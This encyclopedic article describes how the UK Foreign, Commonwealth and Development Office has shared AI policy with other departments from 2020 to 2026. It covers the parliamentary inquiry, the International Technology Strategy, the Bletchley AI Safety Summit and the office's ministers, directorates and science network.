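# The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in UK AI policy

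## How Whitehall divides AI policy, and the Foreign Office's part from 2020 to early 2023

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), or Foreign Office, is the British government department responsible for diplomacy and overseas aid. It was formed in September 2020, when the Foreign and Commonwealth Office merged with the Department for International Development, according to the National Audit Office's *Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office Departmental Overview 2021-22* (2023). It took over the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's embassies and the development department's aid programmes.

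The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has never led the British government's work on artificial intelligence. The departments for digital affairs and for business led that work from 2020 to early 2023. A dedicated technology department then led it until July 2026, when the Prime Minister moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* sets out. But much of AI policy is international, since governments negotiate with each other over technical standards, research partnerships and the safety of advanced systems. The FCDO has supported those negotiations and carried other departments' policy abroad.

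### Lead departments, the centre and the embassies

Whitehall, as the central civil service is known, gives most subjects to a lead department. That department's officials write the policy, and its minister answers for it in Parliament. Other departments with an interest comment on drafts and can object. If the departments cannot agree, a committee of ministers settles the dispute on behalf of the whole Cabinet.

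The Cabinet Office runs those committees and coordinates the departments. No 10, the Prime Minister's office and advisers, is much smaller, but it speaks for the one person who can overrule everyone else. Neither usually leads on a policy, but either can take one over if the Prime Minister cares enough about it.

A department that leads on a subject at home generally also leads on it abroad and sends its own officials to negotiate. The FCDO contributes its posts, meaning embassies, high commissions (the equivalent in Commonwealth countries), consulates and missions to international bodies. The UK had 281 posts in 178 countries and territories in 2021, according to *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, the government's review of foreign, defence and security policy, known as the Integrated Review. Ministers also promised in the review to make ambassadors accountable for the whole government's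 aims as well as the FCDO's. An ambassador who raises AI with a foreign minister may therefore be working from a brief that another department wrote.

Responsibilities can move quickly between departments because the Prime Minister decides who holds them. Such a move is called a "machinery of government change". Most Acts of Parliament give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so a transfer between two secretaries of state often needs only an announcement. The FCDO has lost work this way. In July 2024 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, moved relations with the European Union from the FCDO to the Cabinet Office with a few lines in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024). He later did the same with the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work against threats to national security (Starmer, *Written Statements*, 2026).

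When legal powers or property must formally move between departments, ministers follow up with a transfer of functions order, which is secondary legislation that avoids the need for a new Act. The order can come well after the change itself. Rishi Sunak broke up the business department in February 2023, and the order followed on 3 May, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

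The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) defended prime ministers' power to reorganise departments as worth keeping, but criticised how they use it. It estimated that each wholly new department costs at least £15 million, put the cost of one large merger at around £175 million, and found that prime ministers often announce new structures with little or no planning.

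### Who held AI when the FCDO began

In September 2020 the Office for Artificial Intelligence was responsible for AI policy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a statement to Parliament, describes it as a joint unit of that department (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The split made some sense because DCMS handled data protection and digital regulation, BEIS handled the science budget and industrial policy, and AI fell under both remits.

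The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Strategic Advantage* dates the launch of the National Science and Technology Council to June 2021. The council was a committee of ministers chaired by the Prime Minister and supported by a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office. The Foreign Secretary had a seat on the council, which gave the FCDO a say in setting priorities but no control over AI policy.

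The Integrated Review, published in March 2021, did not change this arrangement. The UK government wrote, "We drive AI policy through the Office for AI," and the work it described under that heading was largely domestic: skills, research money, and the adoption of AI by businesses and the armed forces. That work also included looking for opportunities to collaborate internationally on AI research, ethics and regulation. The FCDO's assignment was more general. Ministers wanted more "regulatory diplomacy", meaning bringing governments, standards bodies and companies together to influence the rules for emerging technologies and data. They also wanted more science and technology diplomacy, building on a network of science officers in over 40 countries. An embassy could reasonably interpret both as covering AI, but neither made the FCDO responsible for setting a British position on it.

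The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, presented by the digital secretary, followed the same pattern. The Office for AI was to work with the Cabinet Office's new strategy unit to find out where AI could serve the government's wider goals. The strategy treated diplomacy and aid as means of delivery. Ministers promised to spend aid on local innovation in developing countries, and to use Britain's position in development and diplomacy to apply AI to problems such as climate change and poverty. Science officers in the embassies were to help universities and investors find foreign partners.

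Who spoke for Britain in international meetings on AI must partly be inferred. The strategy commits "Government", without naming a department, to pursuing energy technology through the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that began work in 2020. Since the Office for AI ran AI policy, that office and its two parent departments most likely held the British seat. The digital department clearly led at the G7, which Britain chaired in 2021. Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, chaired the April meeting of digital and technology ministers. FCDO ministers took part in events around the G7. Amanda Milling, the FCDO's Minister for Asia, later recalled meeting Microsoft at the Future Tech Forum, which Britain hosted during its G7 presidency.

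### The Foreign Affairs Committee investigates

The Foreign Affairs Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the FCDO, opened an inquiry into technology in March 2021. Computer Weekly's *Foreign Affairs Committee launches inquiry into tech* reported that the committee wanted to advise the FCDO on how to lead a strategy for new technologies. The Tony Blair Institute (2021), a think tank, told the MPs that the recent merger that created the FCDO was a chance to combine the development department's goodwill abroad with the old Foreign Office's strengths.

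The witness list in the UK Parliament's *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* includes Google, Meta, Twitter, Amnesty International and the Red Cross. In September 2021 the Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) also questioned Denmark's technology ambassador and Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology. They were among the more awkward witnesses for the FCDO because each held a national post for the subject, while Britain's technology envoy covered only the United States.

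The FCDO itself gave evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The transcript, *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* (2022), is the best public account of how the department organised its technology work at the time. The witnesses were Milling, the minister; Charlotte Watts, the chief scientific adviser and Director for Research and Evidence; and Chris Jones, Director of Delivery and Analysis.

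Technology was a small part of Milling's job. An archived copy of the government's page *Minister of State (Minister for Asia and the Middle East)* lists fifteen responsibilities for her, including two regions of the world, the Overseas Territories, trade and consular policy. "Science and innovation" is eighth. The 2020 list for her predecessor, Nigel Adams, on the page *Minister of State (Minister for Asia)*, did not mention science or technology. The final version of Milling's page shows that the wording of her brief changed to "science and technology" during 2022.

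The work was spread across several teams of officials. Watts ran a large directorate of research analysts, some of them specialists in emerging technology, together with the statisticians and the health and climate scientists who had come from the development department. She had just taken over the Science and Innovation Network from Jones. It had about 200 staff in 40 posts, and the FCDO shared responsibility for it with BEIS. Jones had a team of data specialists. By June 2022 Kumar Iyer ranked above the directors as Director General for Economics, Science and Technology, and he appeared before the same committee with the Foreign Secretary, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *The Foreign Secretary’s Evidence on the Work of the FCDO* (2022). These teams were sizeable, but they worked on everything from vaccines to quantum computing, and Milling and her officials did not say how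 many people worked on AI.

When the chair, Tom Tugendhat, asked what was going badly, Jones replied that the whole government was short of technical experts and that the FCDO often struggled to get enough of the right ones. He said the department's role was to harness domestic policy and amplify it abroad, and that "very rarely do we own that policy". The committee was in effect questioning the department about policies it could describe and promote but not change. When a member later asked where Britain was learning from other countries, Jones began his answer on data rules by saying that other departments took the lead and he did not want to talk for them.

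Alicia Kearns, a committee member who had once worked at the Foreign Office, suspected that its technical specialists were isolated from the rest of the department. In her time there, she said, technology and AI did not seem to reach beyond the units that worked on them. Jones answered that his data specialists were then embedded in the Ukraine crisis team and had done the same for Afghanistan. When she asked about AI, the witnesses mostly discussed the FCDO's own use of it. Officials were looking at whether AI could sort consular cases, map networks of influence or get warnings about weather and pests to farmers. Jones admitted that many colleagues, particularly long-serving diplomats, would be quite scared of what AI might do to their work.

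Stewart Malcolm McDonald questioned Britain's standing. Asked where the country led, Jones named quantum technology and Watts added AI, engineering biology and medicines regulation. Milling listed new technology partnerships with the United States, Australia, Indonesia and the ASEAN group of south-east Asian states. McDonald observed that none was with the European Union, a large neighbouring bloc that sets its own rules. Milling denied that the government's turn towards the Indo-Pacific came at Europe's expense, and Watts pointed to Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that Britain was still trying to join. Horizon concerned science funding, and the committee learned very little about who was talking to Brussels about rules for technology. Milling referred the MPs to a forthcoming international technology strategy for much else. She expected it "shortly", but it appeared more than a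 year later, on 22 March 2023.

### "Incoherent and muted"

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Encoding values*, published on 8 July 2022, called the government's response to emerging technologies "incoherent and muted". The MPs found that ministers had not shown that they understood how technology was affecting foreign policy, and had neglected to develop a strategy for governing it globally. They said the FCDO had not engaged enough with international bodies, other states or companies. They also said Britain was missing from talks between the United States and the EU on technology, and risked having to follow rules set by others. They criticised ministers' reluctance to stop foreign takeovers of important British technology firms, which they said weakened the country's influence abroad.

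Some of this criticism should have been directed at DCMS rather than the FCDO, because DCMS wrote the data and privacy policy that the committee found unclear. The MPs seem to have recognised this problem, because the minister they wanted would also have identified work for departments to share, as ITPro's *Engage with tech giants on foreign policy or risk national security* reported.

The government replied on 24 October 2022. The table lists the committee's main requests alongside the government's answers, which the Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) reported when it published the reply.

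| What the committee wanted | What it reported of the government's reply |
|---|---|
| An FCDO minister with clear responsibility for technology governance | No appointment mentioned |
| A coherent strategy for dealing with countries and companies | The International Technology Strategy, still to come |
| British technology leadership with the government in charge, and work with other countries against digital authoritarianism | A new Technology Centre of Expertise |
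| Clarity on the future of the technology envoy | A larger network of envoys and a wider role |
| Contact with the engineers and product teams in technology companies, as well as their policy staff | An exchange programme, with placements for FCDO officials in companies |
| A clear position on data sharing, privacy and regulation of companies | No decision mentioned |
| Talks with "digital deciders" such as India and Brazil, and an alternative to China's "Digital Silk Road" | No decision mentioned |

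Kearns, who by then chaired the committee, welcomed the promises but said they would have to be judged by their results. Five months later, little had been delivered. Mitchell (2023), in *Trade Promotion*, answering for the FCDO, confirmed that it still had one envoy and planned to recruit a second. Mitchell (2023), in *Technology Centre of Expertise*, described the centre as a digital platform that would direct British staff and foreign partners to sources of knowledge and advice, which is rather different from what its name suggests. A later ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament presents it as a programme to help poorer countries cope with technological change, with four pilot projects in Africa and Asia. That may well be useful aid, but it would not have given the FCDO any more say over British policy on AI.

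There is also little sign of the named minister. Anne-Marie Trevelyan held the Indo-Pacific brief from 2022 to 2024. The last version of the page *Minister of State (Indo-Pacific)* lists economic security and "regulatory and economic diplomacy" among her responsibilities. Technology could fit under either, but it was no longer listed separately.

### The comparison with cyber

The FCDO showed in cyber diplomacy that it could lead on a technical subject. Cyber diplomacy involves agreeing with other states how governments should behave in cyberspace, helping weaker countries defend their networks, and responding when a hostile state attacks. In the Integrated Review, the UK government reported having cyber officers on six continents and formal dialogues with 20 countries. BAE Systems' *The art of digital diplomacy* quotes the FCDO's Cyber Director, Will Middleton, on the need to work out where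 Britain's allies are vulnerable. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK’s Integrated Review and the future of cyber* treats a 2021 speech by Dominic Raab, then Foreign Secretary, as the best guide to the UK's cyber diplomacy policy.

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* covers a cyber and technology security programme with a budget of £12.8 million for the year, of which £7.1 million counted as aid. The FCDO comes first in its list of eight government partners, ahead of the Home Office, DCMS and the National Cyber Security Centre. At the March 2022 hearing, however, the minister, Milling, seemed unfamiliar with the detail of such spending. When Royston Smith asked what had happened to £22 million that the previous Foreign Secretary had pledged for cyber defences in vulnerable countries, she had to ask him to elaborate.

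The difference probably lies in how each subject reached the government. Cyber policy involved a lot of diplomacy from early on, because ministers had to decide whether to blame another state for an attack and whether to impose sanctions. Those are decisions for a foreign ministry, even when it relies on the intelligence agencies to establish what happened. The government first dealt with AI through research grants, skills and business growth, and the officials who understood it worked in DCMS and BEIS. When Sunak announced his new departments in the UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), AI went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose AI Policy Directorate later absorbed the *Office for Artificial Intelligence*.

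## A new technology department and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to mid-2024

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began work on 7 February 2023, with Michelle Donelan as its first Secretary of State. The government formed it from the science side of the business department and the digital side of DCMS. It also absorbed part of the Cabinet Office, according to the National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023). Donelan became responsible for public research funding, online safety and the regulation of AI. On 10 February, the UK government (2023) justified the change by saying that it brought five important technologies "under one roof".

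One of DSIT's six founding priorities was to strengthen international collaboration on science and technology. In March, Viscount Camrose, a hereditary peer, became its first minister for AI and intellectual property.

The FCDO kept its overseas posts, its aid budget, its work at the United Nations, its cyber diplomacy and its share of the Science and Innovation Network, but it gained no new responsibilities. Even the policy on screening foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, which had diplomatic consequences, moved from the business department to the Cabinet Office.

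The FCDO did not appoint a counterpart to Camrose either. James Cleverly was Foreign Secretary until 13 November 2023, when David Cameron replaced him. Among the ministers below them, Trevelyan had a brief that did not list technology separately, and Andrew Mitchell, the development minister, answered questions about aid for technology. A foreign government that wanted to discuss AI with a British minister would have found one more easily at DSIT than at the FCDO.

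### The joint strategy of March 2023

The government published the International Technology Strategy six weeks after it created DSIT. FCDO ministers had been promising the strategy to MPs for a year. Cleverly and Donelan each wrote a foreword and announced the strategy in a joint statement, UK Parliament's *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023). Donelan described it as the means of delivering Britain's technology ambitions abroad. Cleverly wrote about authoritarian states and about working with allies so that the "free world" would shape technical standards.

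In UK government's *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), ministers set out five international priorities for AI:

1. Carry out the National AI Strategy of 2021 and govern AI in a way that encourages responsible innovation.
2. Carry out the Defence AI Strategy.
3. Promote technical standards and "assurance" (ways of checking that a system does what its maker claims) as alternatives to regulation.
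4. Take a leading part in AI discussions at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN, and do more with the Global Partnership on AI.
5. Start an international dialogue on the present and future risks of AI, including "general AI systems".

Ministers did not assign a department, budget or deadline to any of the five. The first two had clear owners, since DSIT had inherited the National AI Strategy and the Ministry of Defence had written the other. The fifth is a fair description of the summit that Sunak announced less than three months later. Either department could have taken it on, but the Prime Minister took it himself.

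Elsewhere in the strategy, ministers did give some work to named departments.

| Commitment | Department named |
|---|---|
| Overseeing the Science and Technology Framework, the domestic plan that the strategy was meant to support | DSIT |
| Watching for future technological developments abroad | DSIT, with other departments and reports from posts |
| Paying for research and new technology to tackle global problems | FCDO |
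| Improving knowledge of technology among the FCDO's own staff | FCDO |
| The Science and Innovation Network | DSIT and FCDO |
| The Digital Access Programme, which supports internet connections and digital skills in five countries | FCDO and DSIT |
| Attracting venture capital firms to Britain | Department for Business and Trade |

The FCDO's commitments concern money, staff and places, while DSIT's concern what Britain should want from technology. Ministers also promised a plan for carrying out the strategy across government, which might have assigned the remaining work.

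The International Technology Strategy set out plans for "the world's most extensive and capable technology diplomacy network", with senior technology envoys in Europe and the Indo-Pacific in addition to the one in the United States. Diplomats would get specialised training, and a secondment programme would build links with the technology industry. The posts were to be "a simple and accessible front door to expertise across government". That is a useful job, but it assumes that most of the expertise is in another department.

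### Cleverly at the Security Council

The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and the country holding it can choose subjects for special meetings. Britain held it in July 2023 and chose AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the meeting a signature event of the British presidency and the Council's first formal meeting on AI. British diplomats wrote the concept note, a short paper explaining the purpose of the discussion to the other members.

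Cleverly chaired the meeting on 18 July. The speakers he invited were António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In his own speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly concentrated on matters within the Council's remit. He said AI could upset the balance of deterrence between states and help governments or terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, though it might also help to stop those weapons spreading. He then set out Britain's four principles, taken directly from the joint strategy, that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient.

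This is the period's clearest case of the FCDO leading on AI. It controlled the forum, its Secretary of State chaired the meeting, and its press office handled the UK government's announcement, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*. Even so, the announcement included a statement from Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan at DSIT, and much of the rest described DSIT's work. The meeting was also a briefing, so the members did not have to agree on anything.

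The FCDO did not always speak for Britain on AI, even at the UN. Oliver Dowden, by then a Cabinet Office minister, gave the annual British speech to the General Assembly in September 2023, and it was largely about AI (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*).

### Who ran Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Sunak had decided to hold it that summer. His government announced it in June, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, on the day he met President Biden at the White House.

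Two months later, outsiders still found it hard to tell who was organising the summit. On 10 August Donelan announced that Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black would lead the preparations as the Prime Minister's representatives, and the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed "who within the U.K. government is in charge" among the open questions. The date and guest list were also open.

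Clifford ran an investment company for technology start-ups and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Black was at Oxford, on leave from the civil service. According to the UK government, he had been Deputy National Security Adviser and a G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who prepares a leader's part in a summit. Neither man came from the FCDO or DSIT, and Clifford later told MPs that both had been "hauled in from outside".

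Black and Clifford worked with DSIT. Donelan opened formal preparations in early September, and the UK government recorded that the two men then began talks with other countries and with the leading AI companies. Six days after the summit, Clifford gave evidence to MPs alongside Emran Mian, the director general at DSIT responsible for digital technology. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest account of how the work was done. Clifford said he had "landed" in the department ten weeks earlier and praised its AI policy directorate, including the officials who worked on international matters. Those officials had been in touch with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly, then daily as the summit approached. Mian said the same officials and ministers handled the G7's talks on AI.

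DSIT's Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, opened each roundtable discussion by presenting its own early research. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested they were working class.

The FCDO's contribution is harder to establish. The Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a description of the risks from the most advanced AI, was published in the joint names of DSIT, the FCDO and No 10, according to a footnote in the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Embassies very probably carried invitations and drafts to foreign ministries, because that is how Britain normally prepares a summit. The practical help is better documented. *Scaling the summit*, published by FCDO Services, the agency that provides the FCDO with secure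 buildings and technology, includes an account by the agency's head of sustainability, who volunteered to look after the Australian delegation. She arranged meetings with other delegations, got ministers to the right rooms and found umbrellas when a storm arrived.

On 9 November, Paul Scully, DSIT's minister for technology, reported the summit's results to Parliament in a written statement, which the Lords received as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

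### The invitation to China

The most delicate foreign policy question of the summit was whether to invite China. The government confirmed the invitation in September, days after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied spying. HuffPost UK described the invitation as Prime Minister Sunak's decision, and Sunak later defended it as his own.

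Cleverly, who had visited Beijing at the end of August, publicly confirmed China's invitation. The Independent reported him as saying that Britain could not protect people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the technology. Liz Truss, the former Prime Minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation and work with allies instead, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reported. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, replied a week before the summit that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Camrose made a more technical case in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that the world would not be safe if China had one method of ensuring safety and everyone else had another.

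Three parts of government defended the decision to invite China, each in its own terms. China's participation was more carefully limited than the public argument suggested. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China took a full part on the first day. On the second, Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of AI. Sunak chaired a separate meeting without China, where a smaller group of like-minded countries and nine companies agreed that governments should test new models for the most serious risks before release.

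Clifford said this had always been the plan. Testing involved security agencies that do not cooperate with China's, and Chinese and Western AI companies had almost no customers in common. He also said he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" over the summer. Clifford, a technology investor on a short appointment, had therefore been dealing directly with Beijing on a subject that the Foreign Secretary was defending in public. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. His closest British equivalent was a minister at DSIT.

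### Seoul, a treaty and an aid programme

After Bletchley, an MP suggested to Mian that the Technology Secretary would represent Britain at later summits unless the Prime Minister wanted to go. Mian replied that ministers would decide. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Prime Minister Sunak joined by video to co-chair the leaders' session with President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, and Technology Secretary Donelan co-chaired the ministers' meeting in person. Britain and South Korea jointly announced that sixteen companies had promised to identify and manage the risks of their models.

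The Council of Europe's convention on AI was the first international treaty on the subject. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The convention commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Britain helped to build agreement during the negotiations. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, also worked with the Council from 2020 on a method for assessing the effects of AI systems, which the Council adopted as HUDERIA. The British negotiators most likely came from DSIT and the bodies it had absorbed, since these were responsible for AI policy.

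A minister from a third department signed the convention. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, did so on 5 September 2024, two months after Labour won the general election. She was probably chosen because the signing took place at a meeting of European justice ministers in Vilnius, more than because of any responsibility for AI policy.

The FCDO has a formal part in every treaty, whichever department negotiates it. To sign one, a minister other than the Prime Minister or Foreign Secretary normally needs a document called "full powers", which the Foreign Secretary issues. FCDO lawyers and treaty officials check the form of the text, and the department keeps the official record. The convention can bind Britain only after the government ratifies it, and the government must first put the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which MPs can object. A year after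 Mahmood signed the convention, Britain had not ratified it.

The FCDO could use aid to act on AI without another department taking the lead. During the Bletchley summit it announced AI for Development, an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and partners in Africa. The money was to help African universities and researchers get computing power and build AI tools that work in African languages. In April 2024 the department took on an official to lead its policy on AI in education, according to the EdTech Hub, a research partnership. The official, who also oversees the Hub's work on AI, is based in the FCDO's Girls' Education Department, an example of how the FCDO's own AI work tended to grow out of its aid programmes rather than its diplomacy.

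AI for Development also addressed a complaint that came up repeatedly at Bletchley. Clifford said delegates had asked where poorer countries fitted in, when only a few companies in the United States, Britain and China could afford to build the most powerful models. DSIT could acknowledge the problem in a declaration, but the FCDO had the budget to act on it, at least on a small scale.

### Technologists or diplomats

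The arguments for letting a specialist department lead AI diplomacy are mainly knowledge and speed. DSIT and the two representatives went from an announcement to an agreed declaration in five months. They had to negotiate with companies as well as governments, and the agreements that gave British researchers access to unreleased models were, in Clifford's words, "hugely complex". He named open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, as one of the hardest subjects at the summit. A diplomat without technical support would struggle to judge which compromise on these models was safe. DSIT was also writing the domestic policy, so its officials knew what Britain could offer. They could also continue the work after the summit, when DSIT staff supported the scientific report that the 28 countries had commissioned, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

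The summit's results persuaded some sceptics. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called it a very good idea and, overall, very well executed, though the school was hardly neutral, since Black was a fellow there. The Institute for Government also considered it a success for Sunak.

Still, much of this is evidence of the Prime Minister's determination rather than of DSIT's effectiveness. Without Sunak's attention, so many governments probably would not have come at such short notice, and even with it the organisers had trouble confirming senior guests. The Institute for Government noted that Kamala Harris, the US Vice-President, confirmed only on 26 October, and that the head of the European Commission had still not done so that day.

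Supporters of the foreign ministry can point to DSIT's lack of diplomatic experience. Mian told the committee that his department needed "to grow our international expertise", and the summit's most experienced diplomatic organiser was on leave from another part of the civil service. The foreign ministry also has to consider the whole of the UK's relationship with another country. Officials who deal with China on AI need to know what is happening over espionage, trade and Taiwan, and whether a concession in one area will cause trouble in another.

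The invitation to Beijing is the best evidence on this side, because its value was diplomatic and took time to appear. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's part in international AI governance, and that senior officials, including the foreign minister, Wang Yi, were calling for measures to prevent humans losing control of AI. That change had causes inside China, and crediting the summit with it would go too far. But embassies routinely keep such conversations going for years, whereas Clifford's appointment lasted about three months.

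The FCDO had not given any minister a clear AI brief, and its one large event of 2023 ended without an agreed text. When the Foreign Affairs Committee took evidence on AI a week before the Bletchley summit, the MPs began by asking outside experts how AI might improve the FCDO's performance (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

Black's record suggests that the choice between the two departments was partly a false one. Bletchley needed someone who could run a summit, working beside people who understood the models, and Sunak got that by borrowing individuals. This was quick but left no permanent arrangement. Clifford's last day was 10 November. When an MP asked Mian whether DSIT would appoint a permanent representative for future summits, he said the department had not decided who would lead.

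## Ministers, directorates and embassies, mid-2024 to July 2026

Keir Starmer's government, elected in July 2024, left AI with DSIT and moved central government's main digital teams there from the Cabinet Office. Feryal Clark became DSIT's minister for AI and digital government, as UKAuthority's *Feryal Clark takes ministerial role for AI and digital government* reported. The new Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, had nobody equivalent in his team.

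### A minister for AI

Civil Service World (2024) listed the six ministers under Lammy mostly by region. None had technology among their published responsibilities. This was a small step backwards, because the last Conservative Europe minister, Nusrat Ghani, had "technology and analysis" among hers, according to the government's page *Minister of State (Europe)*.

Responsibility for AI probably went to whichever minister covered the nearest subject. *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Africa)* lists the United Nations among Lord Collins's responsibilities, *Minister of State (Europe, North America and Overseas Territories)* lists defence and international security among Stephen Doughty's, and *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Indo-Pacific)* lists economic growth and soft power among Catherine West's. West may have handled technology in practice, since she spoke for the FCDO when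 the government relaunched its science network in 2025.

Starmer reshuffled his government in September 2025. Lammy became Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, and Yvette Cooper replaced him as Foreign Secretary, according to *Ministerial appointments* (2025). Seema Malhotra joined the FCDO on 6 September, according to her official biography, *Seema Malhotra MP*. A later version of the page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Indo-Pacific)* lists her responsibilities as the Indo-Pacific, growth, "global tech and artificial intelligence", and departmental operations.

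Malhotra was apparently the first FCDO minister with AI in her published brief. The Foreign Affairs Committee had asked for a named technology minister more than three years earlier. But she held the most junior ministerial rank, covered a large region of the world, and was also an equalities minister in the Department for Education.

### Technology policy and the department's own computers

The FCDO has two sorts of technology unit, those that make policy towards other countries and those that run the department's own computers and data. Their names are easy to confuse.

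The FCDO has had a cyber policy department for more than a decade, and a separate department works on international technology policy. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, asked in *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power* whether merging the two would make their work more coherent. AI makes the question harder to avoid, because a model that finds software flaws matters to both departments.

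A larger unit, a full directorate, deals with hostile activity by other states. It has changed its name at least twice:

- The official biography *Jonny Hall CMG OBE* describes Hall as Director of the Information Threats and Influence Directorate.
- In September 2025 the FCDO called it the Cyber, Information and Tech Threats Directorate, in evidence quoted by Powerbase's *Cyber, Information and Tech Threats Directorate*, an entry in a wiki about lobbying and government communications.
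- In January 2026 Hall appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee as Director of the Hybrid Threats Directorate. "Hybrid threats" are hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation, sabotage and cyber-attacks.

Hall's presence throughout suggests that this was one directorate with a widening remit. Doughty was the minister who sat beside him in January, when the subject was disinformation. Hostile uses of AI therefore seem to have been part of Doughty's security brief, while Malhotra's brief explicitly included AI.

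The Information and Digital Directorate, a unit of the second sort, advertised in July 2025 for someone to run its data science and AI platforms. The advert, FCDO's *Head of Enterprise Data Science and AI Platforms* (2025), says the Foreign Secretary wanted "the most technologically integrated and innovative foreign ministry globally". A later FCDO advert refers to a Digital, Technology and Security Directorate under the chief digital and information officer, which looks like the same directorate renamed or enlarged.

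The Analysis Directorate has a separate Data Science and Innovation Unit, which tries out new methods on policy questions, while the digital directorate builds the systems that everyone uses. FCDO's *Lead Data Scientist*, an advert for a senior job in the unit, offers a salary of £57,500 and caps total pay, including allowances, at £75,400. Pay may partly explain why the department was short of technical experts.

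The FCDO used AI for fairly ordinary tasks. Malhotra listed translation, document classification and data analysis in a written answer of 16 September 2025, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025). She said the department was coordinating its adoption of AI through FCDO.ai and taking part in a government-wide pilot of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

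### Envoys in San Francisco and a partnership in Delhi

Britain's first technology envoy worked from the consulate in San Francisco. The consulate had already moved towards technology under Andrew Whittaker, who became consul general in August 2016 after three years at the national cyber security team, according to the biography *Andrew Whittaker*. In late 2020 the Foreign Office appointed Joe White, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as consul general and technology envoy to the United States. White could talk to technology companies as a founder, which few career diplomats could do. His post was still the only one of its kind when ministers promised more envoys in 2023.

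Britain and India agreed a technology partnership in 2018, and Karen McLuskie ran it from the British High Commission in Delhi. Aspen Ideas, an American festival where she has spoken, describes her as the first British diplomat with a technology portfolio. She later advised the FCDO on emerging technology, including the policy dilemmas that AI creates. She then left to become deputy director of technology at the Department for Business and Trade, although the FCDO was short of specialists in the subject.

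### The science network and its new name

The Science and Technology Network does most of the FCDO's technology work abroad. Its officers are British diplomats and locally hired specialists. The government set it up around 2000 as the Science and Innovation Network and relaunched it under its current name on 27 February 2025.

The press release *UK’s global science and tech ambitions refreshed under new banner* reported that the network had over 130 staff in 65 locations, compared with about 200 staff and 40 posts in 2022. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the network spread out while losing staff. Many locations must have only one or two officers. The network makes up less than 1 per cent of the FCDO's 17,000 staff.

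The FCDO and DSIT owned the network jointly until DSIT's abolition in July 2026. The relaunch shows that they shared it evenly. Lord Vallance, the science minister at DSIT, gave the speech at the FCDO, where Charlotte Watts, still its chief scientific adviser, welcomed the guests. DSIT's press office took the media calls, and the network's enquiries address is an FCDO one. Neither department published a budget with the announcement.

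The network's page, *UK Science and Technology Network*, lists 25 countries in its European region, which includes Israel and Turkey, and 12 countries and territories in Asia Pacific. The network also covers the Americas, India, the Middle East and Africa. Its officers promote British science, arrange collaborations, and report to the UK government on what local researchers and governments are doing. On AI, that could mean introducing a British university to a foreign laboratory or explaining a draft law to DSIT. The balance of this work varies with each country's priorities.

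AI was prominent in the announcement, but none of the successes listed in the press release or on the network's page is about AI. The press release lists Arctic research with Denmark, semiconductors with Japan, quantum technology with the United States, and aid-funded research on Zika and typhoons. The network's page adds offshore wind with France, climate and health with Italy, and marine protection with Chile.

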